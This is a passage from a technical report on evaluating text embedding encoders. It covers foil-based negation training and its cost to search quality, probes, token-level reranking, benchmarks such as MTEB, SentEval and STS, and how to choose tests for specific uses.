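To test this prediction, Ralev and colleagues trained two versions of each of four encoders. One version learned from 100,000 search triplets from Natural Questions, a collection of questions people typed into Google. The other learned from a mixture of search triplets and 23,857 foil triplets. Each foil kept most of a sentence's words but changed a negation, a spatial relation, or the order or attachment of words.

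The researchers then measured search quality on NanoBEIR, a small version of a standard set of search tasks. Their main measure was nDCG@10, which scores the first ten results for each query:

$$\text{nDCG@10}=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i=1}^{10}\frac{g_i}{\log_2(i+1)}$$

Here *g*ᵢ is 1 if the result at rank *i* is relevant and 0 if it isn't, and *Z* is the highest possible sum for that query. If only one document is relevant, the score is 1 when it comes first, 0.5 when it comes third and 0 when it is not in the top ten. The table also shows the percentage of queries whose first result is relevant.

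| Encoder | nDCG@10, search triplets only | nDCG@10, with foils | Change | Relevant result first, search triplets only | Relevant result first, with foils |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM, 6 layers | 0.439 | 0.401 | −8.7% | 39.3% | 34.6% |
| MiniLM, 12 layers | 0.467 | 0.424 | −9.2% | 42.4% | 36.9% |
| GTE-small | 0.481 | 0.442 | −8.1% | 44.4% | 38.9% |
| GTE-ModernBERT-base | 0.543 | 0.324 | −40.3% | 49.3% | 27.5% |

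All four encoders got worse at search, and GTE-ModernBERT went from the best of the four to the worst.

In return, the encoders became somewhat better at separating sentences from foils. After training on search triplets alone, they gave spatial foils a cosine of nearly 1 with the original sentence, and they scored foils with a negation or a changed word order about as high as true matches. Training on foils clearly lowered the cosines for negation and spatial relations. The average cosine also fell for word order and attachment, but these foils still did not form a distinct group. The encoders therefore improved least on the contrast that is hardest for a single vector, as the theory would predict.

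The way Ralev and colleagues built the foil triplets may also explain the loss in search quality. In each triplet, the same-meaning version is the original sentence itself. The two copies have a cosine of 1, or close to 1 if dropout is on, before training starts, so the encoder can improve only by pushing other sentences away. It learns from these triplets that changing a word matters, but not that a rewording can preserve meaning. An encoder that separated any two different strings would do very well on the triplets and badly at search, where a question and the passage that answers it may share few words. SimCSE got worse in much the same way when its developers turned off dropout.

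The result for GTE-ModernBERT fits this explanation better than the idea that the vector is too small. Its embeddings have 768 numbers, twice as many as those of the other three encoders, so it should have had the most room for extra distinctions. Training took only about four minutes per version, and longer training might change the size of the loss. A version with real paraphrases in the foil triplets would help distinguish between the two explanations, but the study doesn't include one.

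### Training on negation and hedging

The negation training by Truong and colleagues, which lowered MPNet's cosine between "Global warming is real" and "Global warming is a hoax", used hedged sentences as its same-meaning versions instead of copies of the original. For example, it trained the model to place "I will go to school" closer to "I will probably go to school" than to "I will not go to school". GPT-3.5 wrote four negated versions and two hedged versions of each of about 31,000 sentences. The negations used "not", words such as "no" and "never", prefixes such as "un-", or a word with the opposite meaning.

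The paper reports large gains on negation with general performance nearly intact. The average for general tests supports this, but it hides a large loss in search:

| Test | MPNet before | MPNet after |
|---|---|---|
| NevIR: search among documents that differ in a negation | 8.1 | 40.6 |
| ExcluIR: search queries that exclude something | 69.3 | 73.1 |
| Average of four negation tests | 32.1 | 54.2 |
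| Average of 56 general tests | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| General tests: classification | 65.1 | 69.7 |
| General tests: human similarity ratings | 80.3 | 77.5 |
| General tests: clustering | 43.7 | 36.9 |
| General tests: search | 43.1 | 35.8 |

The general tests come from MTEB, a widely used benchmark for embeddings. The search score fell by 17%, about twice as much as for the three smaller encoders of Ralev and colleagues. Gains in classification, especially of sentiment, offset much of this drop in the average score. The study is therefore consistent with the trade-off, as is another version of MPNet in the same comparison, which other researchers had trained on about 80,000 negation pairs. That version averaged 46.4 on the negation tests, but its search score was only 36.1.

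Truong and colleagues also trained MPNet on the hedged and negated sentences separately. They filled the gaps in the triplets with sentences from the same collection as the originals, and tested the resulting models on a smaller set of general tasks.

| Same-meaning versions | Foils | Negation tests, average | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 32.1 | 48.5 |
| Hedged | From the collection | 30.0 | 48.8 |
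| From the collection | New negations | 55.6 | 30.9 |
| Hedged | New negations | 54.2 | 34.6 |

These results weaken the explanation that identical copies caused the loss in search. The search score fell by 36% when the foils were new negations, even though the same-meaning versions were not copies of the originals. They came from a collection that draws on entailment pairs, shortened and simplified sentences, and image captions. Forgetting is another possible cause, because none of these triplets contained search queries. But the version trained on hedged sentences and the collection's own foils had no queries in its training data either, and it kept its search score. This evidence against forgetting isn't conclusive, because that version also learned nothing useful about negation and may have changed very little.

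MPNet improved on the negation tests after training on only 10,000 triplets. With more triplets, its negation scores kept rising but its general scores fell. The researchers judged about 150,000 triplets to be the best balance.

Both studies therefore give evidence of a trade-off under the training methods they used, but they don't show that geometry makes it unavoidable. A stronger test would be to train models for longer on different mixtures of search queries, free paraphrases and foils, and check whether any mixture keeps both abilities.

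### Information that barely affects the cosine

The embedding may still contain the distinctions that cosine similarity misses, and a trained probe could detect them. If so, a different comparison method could use them without changing the encoder.

*Similarity Is Not Logic* (Alshehri, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern for negation in CLIP's text embeddings. Negating an object's name shifts its embedding in a fairly consistent direction. Across many kinds of object, these shifts had an average pairwise cosine of 0.62. But this direction hardly affects how CLIP ranks photos. The rankings for pairs of queries such as "a dog" and "no dog" had a rank correlation of 0.94. For a negated query, a photo without the object scored higher than a photo with it only about 12% of the time.

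The researchers then split the embedding *t* of a query such as "no dog" into two parts. One part, *t*∥, lies along the embedding of "a dog", and the other, *t*⊥, is at a right angle to it. They multiplied the second part by a factor λ:

$$t_\lambda=t_\parallel+\lambda\,t_\perp$$

With λ = 1, this is the original embedding. As λ grew, the share of correctly ordered photos rose from 12% to about 66%. The original embedding therefore contained the information, but too weakly to order most photos correctly. Increasing λ did not help with "neither A nor B". The part at a right angle to both objects' embeddings pointed the wrong way, and ranking by it alone was right only 17% of the time.

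Five versions of CLIP that other researchers had trained on negation or other hard foils were right only 9% to 19% of the time on the single-negation test. Alshehri and colleagues did much better by handling the negation outside the encoder. They converted a photo's score for "dog" to a probability *p* and ranked photos for "no dog" by 1 − *p*. This ranking was right 88.7% of the time. These results all come from comparing text with images, so they are only suggestive for encoders that compare two sentences.

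Moghadasi (2026), in *Semantically Rich, Metrically Affect-Blind*, found a similar pattern for sentiment in eleven text encoders. A trained probe could tell positive from negative film-review sentences with up to 91.3% accuracy, reached with embeddings from Qwen3-Embedding-4B. But pairs of sentences with the same sentiment had an average cosine only 0.029 higher than pairs with opposite sentiments. Across the eleven encoders, this margin ranged from 0.003 to 0.064.

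The likely reason is that sentiment accounts for a small part of the variation between embeddings, 2.4% to 6.7% in the four encoders for which Moghadasi gives figures. If a sentiment coordinate made up 4% of an embedding's squared length, reversing its sign and changing nothing else would lower the cosine only from 1 to 0.96 − 0.04 = 0.92.

An encoder can still capture a property when the margin is small. Even topic, which encoders clearly separate, had a margin of only 0.02 to 0.08 in the three encoders tested. The margin also depends on each encoder's range of cosines. E5-large had a smaller sentiment margin than Qwen3-Embedding-4B (0.023 against 0.029) but was better at ranking sentences by sentiment. It scored 72.2 against Qwen3's 64.3 on a measure where a perfect ranking scores 100 and a random one about 50.

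Moghadasi also trained a small network to convert the embeddings into new ones that emphasize sentiment. With 4,000 labelled sentences, this raised Qwen3's ranking score from 64.3 to 90.3. In the three encoders checked for side effects, the new embeddings were again worse at representing general similarity, and their correlation with human similarity ratings fell by 38 to 41 points. Appending the new numbers to the original embedding reduced this loss to between 2.4 and 12.0 points.

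Ahtesham and Zhong (2026), in *Invariant Atoms*, searched the hidden states of seven text-generating models for directions that respond to meaning in general. They used 1,400 original sentences, each with about 24 rewordings and 21 changes in meaning, such as a negation, a different quantity or a changed relation. From these they learned 256 directions along which changes in meaning should move the hidden state a lot and rewordings only a little. To test the directions, they divided the squared movement for a change in meaning by the average squared movement for rewordings of the same sentence.

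With random directions, this ratio was between 0.57 and 0.86, so rewording moved the hidden states more than changing the meaning did. This agrees with the many tests in which a paraphrase moved an embedding further than an antonym did. The learned directions raised the ratio to between 1.05 and 2.05. For sentences unrelated to the training sentences, it was between 0.96 and 1.76, so the directions mostly carried over, but not in every model.

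These directions respond to wording as well as meaning, though less strongly than other directions do. The set of "rewordings" also includes questions and commands, which arguably don't mean the same as the original statement. Still, the directions helped match rewordings to their originals. With only 256 numbers kept per hidden state, the learned directions ranked the right original first for 29% to 46% of rewordings, compared with 20% to 29% for an equally short summary that kept the largest sources of variation.

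### Probes can respond to the wrong property

A trained probe's accuracy is weaker evidence than it seems, because the probe may be detecting something that only tends to accompany the property of interest. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) gives a simple proof. Let *T* be 1 if a restaurant review praises the service and 0 if it doesn't, and let *N* be the same for the food. A probe that outputs *T* perfectly separates reviews that praise the service from those that don't. So does a probe that outputs *T* + 0.5*N*, because its scores are at least 1 when the review praises the service and at most 0.5 when it doesn't. But the second probe's score also depends on whether the review praises the food.

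Klein found the same thing in real probes. Several probes on the hidden states of Qwen2.5-7B were trained on reviews chosen so that opinions of food and service agreed 90% of the time. They were equally good at recognizing praise for the service, but rewriting only the comments about food shifted the probes' service scores by 54% to 83% of the average gap between scores for good and bad service. When the two opinions were unrelated in the training data, the shifts for the best probes fell to between 2% and 28%.

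A probe for reversed meaning could fail in the same way. If every reversal in its training data contains "not", it may learn only to detect that word. Training data like SemAntoNeg's, where "not" appears equally often in sentences that keep and reverse the meaning, would reduce this risk. Moghadasi's sentiment probes probably face little risk from negation words. In Klein's tests on Amazon reviews, negation was more than twice as common in negative reviews as in positive ones. But adding or removing it without changing the opinion moved the most accurate probes' scores by only 2% to 12% of the gap.

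### Comparing sentences token by token

A search system can also keep the ordinary embeddings for a first search and compare the best candidates more closely afterwards. Ralev and colleagues retrieved 100 candidates by cosine, then calculated the cosine between every token of the query and every token of each candidate. The result is a table of similarities. Here is a simplified one for "dog bit man" and "man bit dog", with 1 for identical words and 0 for different ones:

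| | man | bit | dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| **dog** | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **bit** | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **man** | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A common way to turn such a table into a score is MaxSim, which takes the highest value in each row and averages them. For a query with *m* tokens and a table with entries *M*ᵢⱼ, this is

$$\text{MaxSim}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max_j M_{ij}$$

In the example, every row contains a 1, so MaxSim gives a perfect score to a sentence with the opposite roles. In a real encoder, a token's vector depends on its context, so the score would be slightly lower. The table still shows the difference, because the matches run from top right to bottom left instead of from top left to bottom right, as they would for two identical sentences. A small network trained on such tables can learn to recognize these patterns.

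The results match this reasoning. MaxSim was the best method for reordering search results when the encoder stayed fixed, but it scored foils almost the same as identical sentences. Two small trained networks, a convolutional network and a transformer, gave the foils much lower scores. When Ralev and colleagues trained the transformer together with the encoder, it did best on spatial relations and improved search the most reliably. Token-by-token comparison therefore reduced the trade-off seen with single vectors.

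However, the test with foils measures only the average score for foils, not for paraphrases of the same sentences, so a network that rejected everything except exact copies would look excellent. The transformer's good search results make it unlikely that the transformer does this, since relevant passages are not copies of the query. But those results don't show how well it accepts a free paraphrase while rejecting a close foil.

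Using the tables instead of cosine for the whole search can make the results worse. Kang and colleagues trained a small network on similarities between caption tokens and image patches. It scored 63.7% on a test of spatial relations, compared with 30.5% for CLIP and 25% for guessing. But when Alshehri and colleagues tested the method on ordinary image search, the right photo was among the first five results for only 34.6% of captions, compared with 55.3% for a slightly different version of CLIP.

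A language model that reads both texts together can capture more than a table of token similarities. Truong and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct which of two documents fitted a query better. It ranked both documents correctly for both queries in 74.0% of the NevIR items without extra training, compared with 40.6% for MPNet after its negation training. Llama is many times larger, so the difference doesn't come only from reading the texts together. It is also too slow to run on every document in a large collection, so it would need a shortlist from a faster search. Neither Llama nor a token-by-token comparison can recover a document missing from that shortlist.

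## What the tests add to scores on downstream tasks

An encoder that cannot represent word order can do as well on many practical tasks as one that can. Hill, Cho and Korhonen compared 21 encoders in two ways in *Learning Distributed Representations of Sentences from Unlabelled Data* (2016). In the supervised evaluation, they trained a classifier on the embeddings for each of six tasks, such as sorting film reviews into positive and negative. In the unsupervised evaluation, they correlated the cosine similarity of two sentences' embeddings with human ratings of how related the sentences are.

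| Encoders | Average score on supervised tasks | Average correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive to word order | 76.3 | 0.42 |
| Blind to word order | 76.6 | 0.55 |

One explanation Hill and colleagues suggest is that sentences whose meaning depends on word order may be rare. Another is that the evaluations may contain too few of them. To support the second, they point to TF-IDF, which only counts words. It reached a correlation of 0.58 on one large set of ratings, while SkipThought reached 0.27. But the two groups of encoders also differ in training and embedding length, so the averages don't isolate the effect of word order.

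Different encoders also did best in the two evaluations. One network had learned to restore sentences with some words deleted and others swapped. With a trained classifier, it was the best of all at recognizing paraphrases (76.4%), yet its cosines had a correlation of only 0.17 with the same large set of ratings. Cronbach's alpha measures consistency and is close to 1 when the encoders that do well on one test also do well on the others. It was 0.90 for the supervised tasks and 0.93 for the unsupervised ones, but 0.81 for all of them together.

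### The main benchmarks

SentEval, a toolkit from 2018, standardized supervised evaluation. The encoder stays fixed, and a small classifier learns each task from its embeddings. In the version that Mahajan and colleagues used for *ALIGN-SIM*, four of the seven tasks classify opinions as positive or negative. The other three distinguish subjective sentences from objective ones, identify the type of a question, and recognize paraphrases in news articles. Only the paraphrase task compares two sentences.

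Semantic textual similarity, or STS, is the usual unsupervised evaluation. People rate pairs of sentences, typically from 0 to 5, and the score is the Spearman rank correlation between the ratings and the encoder's cosines. If *dᵢ* is the difference between a pair's rank by rating and its rank by cosine, and there are *n* pairs without ties, the correlation is

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

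A high baseline doesn't lower this score, because only the order of the cosines counts. But most of the ordering is easy. In one collection, people rated "A woman riding a brown horse" and "A young girl riding a brown horse" 4.4 for similarity, and two headlines about elections in Iran and Mali 0.4. Counting shared words would rank these two pairs correctly. Near copies with different meanings are uncommon. Chiang and colleagues measured word overlap on a scale that runs to 100, and found an average of 55.8 for the pairs in STS-B, a standard collection, and 92.9 for those in HEROS.

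The Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB) combines both kinds of evaluation. It appeared in 2023 and has become the standard leaderboard for embedding models, according to *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026). *Balancing hierarchical representation and quantization* (2026) lists its English task types:

| Task type | Procedure | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | Train a classifier on the embeddings | Accuracy |
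| Clustering | Group the texts automatically | V-measure: agreement with known categories |
| Pair classification | Judge from the cosine whether two texts match | Average precision |
| Reranking | Put the relevant texts in a short list first | Mean average precision |
| Retrieval | Find relevant documents in a collection | nDCG@10 |
| STS | Rank sentence pairs by cosine | Spearman correlation with ratings |
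| Summarization | Compare machine-written summaries with human ones | Spearman correlation with ratings |

The benchmark has since expanded into several versions. The original English version had 56 datasets, and the current one has 41. *Bagging-Based Model Merging for Robust General Text Embeddings* (2026) also describes a version for computer code and RTEB, a test of retrieval in fields such as law, finance and healthcare, which is still in beta. The multilingual version covers more than 250 languages. Its developers used correlations between tasks to choose a smaller set that preserves the ranking of models, according to *BidirLM* (2026), which also lists versions for images and audio. *Omni-Embed-Mini* (2026) explains that many papers report only a subset because the full catalogue takes days of computing, even for a small encoder.

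Overall scores therefore need careful interpretation. MTEB publishes one average over all tasks and another that first averages within each task type. If a model scored 50 on each of ten retrieval tasks and 30 on one summarization task, the first average would be 48.2 and the second 40. Scores also depend on the software used to compute them. Lin and colleagues avoided MTEB's own STS code because its results are inconsistent with those from the code most comparable papers use.

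### SentEval and ALIGN-SIM on the same thirteen encoders

Mahajan and colleagues ran all thirteen *ALIGN-SIM* encoders on SentEval. OpenAI's ada-002 came first with an average accuracy of 90.23%, and Sentence-BERT came fifth with 86.90%. On the semantic distinction test, which compares paraphrases with unrelated sentences, Sentence-BERT came first for Quora questions with 91.1, and ada-002 came tenth with 60.5.

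Across all thirteen encoders, the two rankings are almost uncorrelated. The squared differences in rank add up to 374, so the rank correlation is 1 − (6 × 374)/(13 × 168), or −0.03. This figure is the report's own calculation from the published scores.

Much of the mismatch comes from *ALIGN-SIM*'s penalty for a high random-pair baseline. After the baseline correction described earlier, every encoder averages between about 0.75 and 0.90 over the three collections, except Bloom, whose lead is too small for the calculation. The rank correlation with SentEval then rises to roughly 0.2, also by this report's calculation. With twelve encoders scoring that close together, a correlation of 0.2 can't be distinguished from chance.

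A trained classifier can also make up for a high baseline. It calculates a score *w* · *u* + *b* from an embedding *u*, where the weights *w* and the constant *b* come from training. Suppose an encoder adds the same vector *c* to every embedding. The classifier can cancel it by changing the constant:

$$w\cdot(u+c)+(b-w\cdot c)=w\cdot u+b$$

Cosine doesn't correct for a shift shared by all the embeddings. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine of 0, but adding (3, 3) to both gives (4, 3) and (3, 4), which have a cosine of 0.96. The classifier's accuracy can stay the same after this shift, and the classifier can also give extra weight to the few coordinates that reflect sentiment.

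The SentEval average also hides differences between tasks. LASER came last overall (72.04%) but third on news paraphrases (75.19%), just behind Sentence-BERT and InferSent. Mistral scored 96.00% on question types but only 61.39% on paraphrases, the lowest score for that task. Someone who needs to compare sentences would learn more from the paraphrase scores than from the average.

The mismatch persists with newer encoders and a better test. *Structure Retention in Embedding Spaces as a Predictor of Benchmark Performance* (Myntti, Kanerva and colleagues, 2026) lists multilingual MTEB scores from around February 2026. Seven of those encoders also have scores on ALEE, the triplet test that uses translations as reference sentences.

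| Encoder | Multilingual MTEB | ALEE average (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 70.58 | 80.1 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 64.34 | 69.1 |
| Multilingual E5-large-instruct | 63.22 | 88.2 |
| EmbeddingGemma | 61.15 | 78.7 |
| Multilingual E5-large | 58.62 | 85.4 |
| LaBSE | 52.07 | 87.9 |
| Granite (107 million parameters) | 51.81 | 71.4 |

The rank correlation, also calculated for this report, is −0.07. Seven encoders are too few to rule out a moderate relationship in either direction. Still, one could not have predicted from the MTEB column that LaBSE would come second on ALEE.

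### Equal similarity scores, unequal behavior

Even STS, which uses cosine directly, can give nearly the same score to encoders that treat negation very differently. Chiang and colleagues give two pairs of examples from HEROS:

| Encoder | STS average | Synonym | Negated main verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large, trained on 1.17 billion pairs | 81.07 | 0.928 | 0.884 |
| DistilRoBERTa, trained on paraphrases | 81.12 | 0.926 | 0.734 |
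| SNCSE RoBERTa-large | 81.77 | 0.939 | 0.944 |
| MPNet, trained on paraphrases | 81.57 | 0.934 | 0.707 |

The last two columns show similarity to the original sentence, adjusted for each encoder's baseline. SNCSE places a negated sentence slightly closer to the original than one with a synonym substituted, while MPNet places it much further away. Someone choosing an encoder cannot learn from its STS average which behaviour to expect.

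### Shuffling the words of a task's own inputs

A tester can also apply the changes to a benchmark's own texts and see whether accuracy falls. Chavan, Patankar and colleagues (2023), in *SenTest*, trained two encoders for four classification tasks and then altered the test texts. The results for MPNet, in percent, were:

| Test texts | BBC News topics | Film review sentiment | Emotions in tweets | Question types |
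|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.3 | 93.8 | 93.3 | 96.6 |
| All words shuffled | 97.0 | 85.5 | 81.8 | 76.8 |
| Some words replaced by synonyms | 97.6 | 93.2 | 78.7 | 95.4 |

The BBC articles average 421 words, so even a shuffled one contains plenty of vocabulary about sport or politics. The near-constant accuracy shows that the words alone are enough to identify the topic, so the task is useless as a test of word order. The encoder may still be sensitive to order. A fall in accuracy wouldn't prove that a task requires word order, because shuffled text is also unlike anything in the training data.

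Poorly chosen synonyms may have caused the large drop for emotions after synonym replacement. Chavan and colleagues' software often chose words with similar word vectors without regard to context, which can easily produce a word with a different emotional tone.

They also trained a classifier to tell shuffled texts from originals by their embeddings, and it was right about 90% of the time for questions and 99.8% for news. They conclude that the embeddings contain information about word order that the task classifiers don't use. However, the shuffling program also removed punctuation and capital letters. Unless the originals went through the same cleaning, the classifier may have detected missing punctuation.

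In *Out of Order*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020) did a similar experiment with GLUE, a popular set of language tasks. They trained BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT on each task and kept only test examples that the model had classified correctly, with equal numbers of both answers. They then changed the word order of one sentence in each example. Accuracy was therefore 100% before the change and should have dropped to 50% on any task that strictly required word order.

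| Task | Words shuffled (%) | Two nouns swapped (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Is the sentence grammatical? | 50.7 | 71.8 |
| Does one text entail the other? | 75.7 | 85.9 |
| Are two Quora questions duplicates? | 83.2 | 86.9 |
| Are two news sentences paraphrases? | 83.9 | 96.5 |
| Is the film review positive? | 84.0 | 97.8 |
| Does the passage answer the question? | 89.4 | 94.3 |

Performance fell to chance only on the grammar task. For film reviews, a single word often determined the answer. When a sentiment dictionary listed the most influential word as positive, the review was always positive, and when it listed the word as negative, the review was negative 94.4% of the time.

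The noun swaps reveal more for pairs of sentences. Swapping two nouns in a sentence often changes its meaning, so that it no longer paraphrases the other sentence in the pair. A model that still answers "paraphrase" is then wrong, although that answer counts as correct in the table's score.

The models' correlation with human ratings on STS-B also fell only slightly, from 89.67 to 87.80, when the researchers shuffled the words in the first sentence of every pair. These models read both sentences together, so they could have compared word order directly if the ratings had required it. An encoder could therefore score near the top of this benchmark while ignoring word order.

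### Rewording a benchmark

Rewording the inputs tests invariance in the same way. *PTEB*'s paraphrases lowered STS scores by 3.89 points on average, but the effect varied by task. The same five encoders lost 5.79 points on a classification task with banking questions, 3.09 on a clustering task, and only 0.64 on a paraphrase task with Twitter posts, where EmbeddingGemma gained 4.87.

Frank and Afli (2026), in *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)*, extended this approach to eight kinds of rewriting. They used a language model to paraphrase, lengthen, summarize or translate the texts of 32 MTEB datasets, and tested 16 encoders. English scores fell by 8.4 points on average, or by 4.6 points without translation, which an encoder meant only for English isn't expected to handle.

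Rewriting also changed which encoder was best. NV-Embed-v2 fell from first place to fourth on the English data, and F2LLM-v2-4B took its place. Frank and Afli measure such changes with Kendall's τ, which compares every possible pair of encoders:

$$\tau=\frac{\text{pairs in the same order}-\text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

For English paraphrases, the average τ was 0.706, so about 85% of pairs kept their order. For lengthened texts, it was 0.486, so about 74% did. Larger encoders scored higher before and after rewriting, but in three model families the gap between the two scores stayed around five points.

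Some of the loss may reflect changes in meaning. When people rated STS-B pairs before and after paraphrasing, their ratings differed by 0.65 on average on the 0-to-5 scale. But when Frank and Afli split the datasets into random halves, the encoders ranked in much the same order of robustness on both halves, with typical correlations between 0.82 and 0.96 for English. Robustness to rewording therefore seems to be a stable property of an encoder, and an ordinary MTEB score doesn't show it.

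### Does passing a test predict better results?

There is little evidence that passing a perturbation test improves ordinary search, duplicate detection or clustering. Chiang and colleagues left the relationship between HEROS and SentEval to future work. The two small comparisons above showed almost no correlation.

A related measure of structure does predict some downstream scores. In *Structure Retention*, Myntti and colleagues took pairs of texts, such as a question and its answer, and counted how many of one text's ten nearest neighbors were also among the other's ten. Across 25 encoders, this overlap had a rank correlation of 0.89 with retrieval scores on a set of science questions, and between 0.89 and 0.97 with scores for matching translations. For a task involving contradictory sentences, the correlation ranged from −0.23 to 0.39, depending on the language. That task had only 90 pairs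 per language, so the contrast is only suggestive. The overlap also comes from the same data as the benchmark score, so it is a less impressive predictor than a result on separate test sentences would be.

Training experiments give more direct evidence. Pham and colleagues first trained RoBERTa to recognize sentences in which they had swapped two words, then trained it on the GLUE tasks as usual. This made the model much more sensitive to word order, and its accuracy on shuffled Quora questions fell to 77.1%, compared with 87.7% for the ordinary version. But the extra training barely helped it detect duplicates among normal Quora questions, where accuracy rose only from 91.12% to 91.19%. The largest average gain on any task was one percentage point, for entailment, and sentiment classification got slightly worse.

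For search, the outcome depends on what the collection contains. Training on negations or other foils made encoders better at search tasks built around negation and worse at ordinary search. In *Your Prompt Should Do More*, Myntti, Kanerva and colleagues (2026) show that invariance to paraphrase can be a problem too. They gave Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B questions with an instruction to find the passage that answers each one, and added a paraphrase of every question to the collection. The percentages show how often the right passage ranked first.

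| Texts added to the collection | Before further training | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 70.6% |
| Other questions | 68.5% | 70.2% |
| Paraphrases of the same questions | 1.4% | 47.0% |

The original encoder placed the reworded question next to the original question. A paraphrase test rewards this, but it was the wrong result here because the user wanted an answer. MTEB doesn't detect this problem because its collections rarely contain texts that resemble the query but don't satisfy the request.

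The further training used the paraphrases as wrong answers for question answering and as right answers for a separate similarity task, with an instruction indicating which task applied. Scores on the English MTEB hardly changed. An encoder can therefore learn a new distinction without ruining its other abilities, at least when ordinary search examples remain in the training mix. The study doesn't show that the same training would work for reversed meanings, which no instruction marks in advance.

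A perturbation test can predict how an encoder will treat inputs that contain the same kind of change. Choosing a test therefore starts with identifying the changes that real inputs will contain.

### Choosing tests for topic search

Suppose a health charity wants visitors to find its articles with queries such as "Does aspirin prevent strokes?" Synonyms, paraphrases, typos and loose keywords should make little difference to the results. Replacing "aspirin" with "ibuprofen" should change them, but adding a negation need not, as in the earlier example of drug trials.

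MTEB's retrieval score is a reasonable way to shortlist encoders, and better than the overall average. The main score should be nDCG@10 on real queries and the charity's own articles. The charity should then repeat this test with reworded queries. As a minimum check, Frank and Afli recommend paraphrasing plus either lengthening or summarizing, whichever fits the use, and adding translation only if users write in several languages.

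With made-up results for two encoders, the choice could look like this:

| Test | Encoder A | Encoder B |
|---|---|---|
| nDCG@10, original queries | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| nDCG@10, paraphrased queries | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| nDCG@10, keywords only | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Triplet accuracy on negation | 88% | 61% |

Encoder B is the better choice. It does slightly worse on the original queries, but its steadier results when visitors use other words matter more, and encoder A's advantage on negation has no value for this purpose. If the site also stores visitors' questions, the charity should add a test with paraphrased questions in the collection, or search the articles separately.

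### Choosing tests for contradictory instructions

Suppose a company wants to find conflicts among 10,000 written staff instructions, such as "Ask for identification before every refund" and "Issue refunds without asking for identification". These form about 50 million pairs, so the company should first use an encoder to shortlist pairs about the same subject. It can then check each shortlisted pair for conflict with a model that processes both instructions together.

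For the shortlist, contradictory instructions should have a high cosine. An encoder that places a sentence far from its negation would be a poor choice, because the shortlist might leave out the pairs the company is looking for. Cosine alone isn't enough for the second step, since a low value could mean that two instructions conflict or that they are unrelated.

The company should score the two steps separately. For the shortlist, the important number is recall, the share of known conflicts that it contains. For the second step, the test pairs should include the following changes:

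| Change to an instruction | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| Free paraphrase | No conflict |
| Negated antonym ("Keep the door locked" and "Do not leave the door unlocked") | No conflict |
| Negation or antonym | Conflict |
| Different limit ("Reply within exactly 2 days" and "Reply within exactly 5 days") | Depends on whether one reply can satisfy both |
| Swapped roles ("Managers must inform staff" and "Staff must inform managers") | Different, but no conflict |

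Swapping the roles of staff and managers in an instruction changes its meaning, so a duplicate detector should keep the two versions apart. Such pairs are a useful test because they don't conflict either: staff and managers can follow both instructions. The test set should include conflicts and paraphrases, each with high and low word overlap, and the company should report the error rate for each kind of change.

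It should also report precision, the share of flagged pairs that conflict, at a realistic rate of conflicts. If one shortlisted pair in 100 is a conflict and the second model correctly classifies 95% of conflicts and 95% of harmless pairs, it will flag about six pairs in every 100, and only about one of those will be a real conflict.
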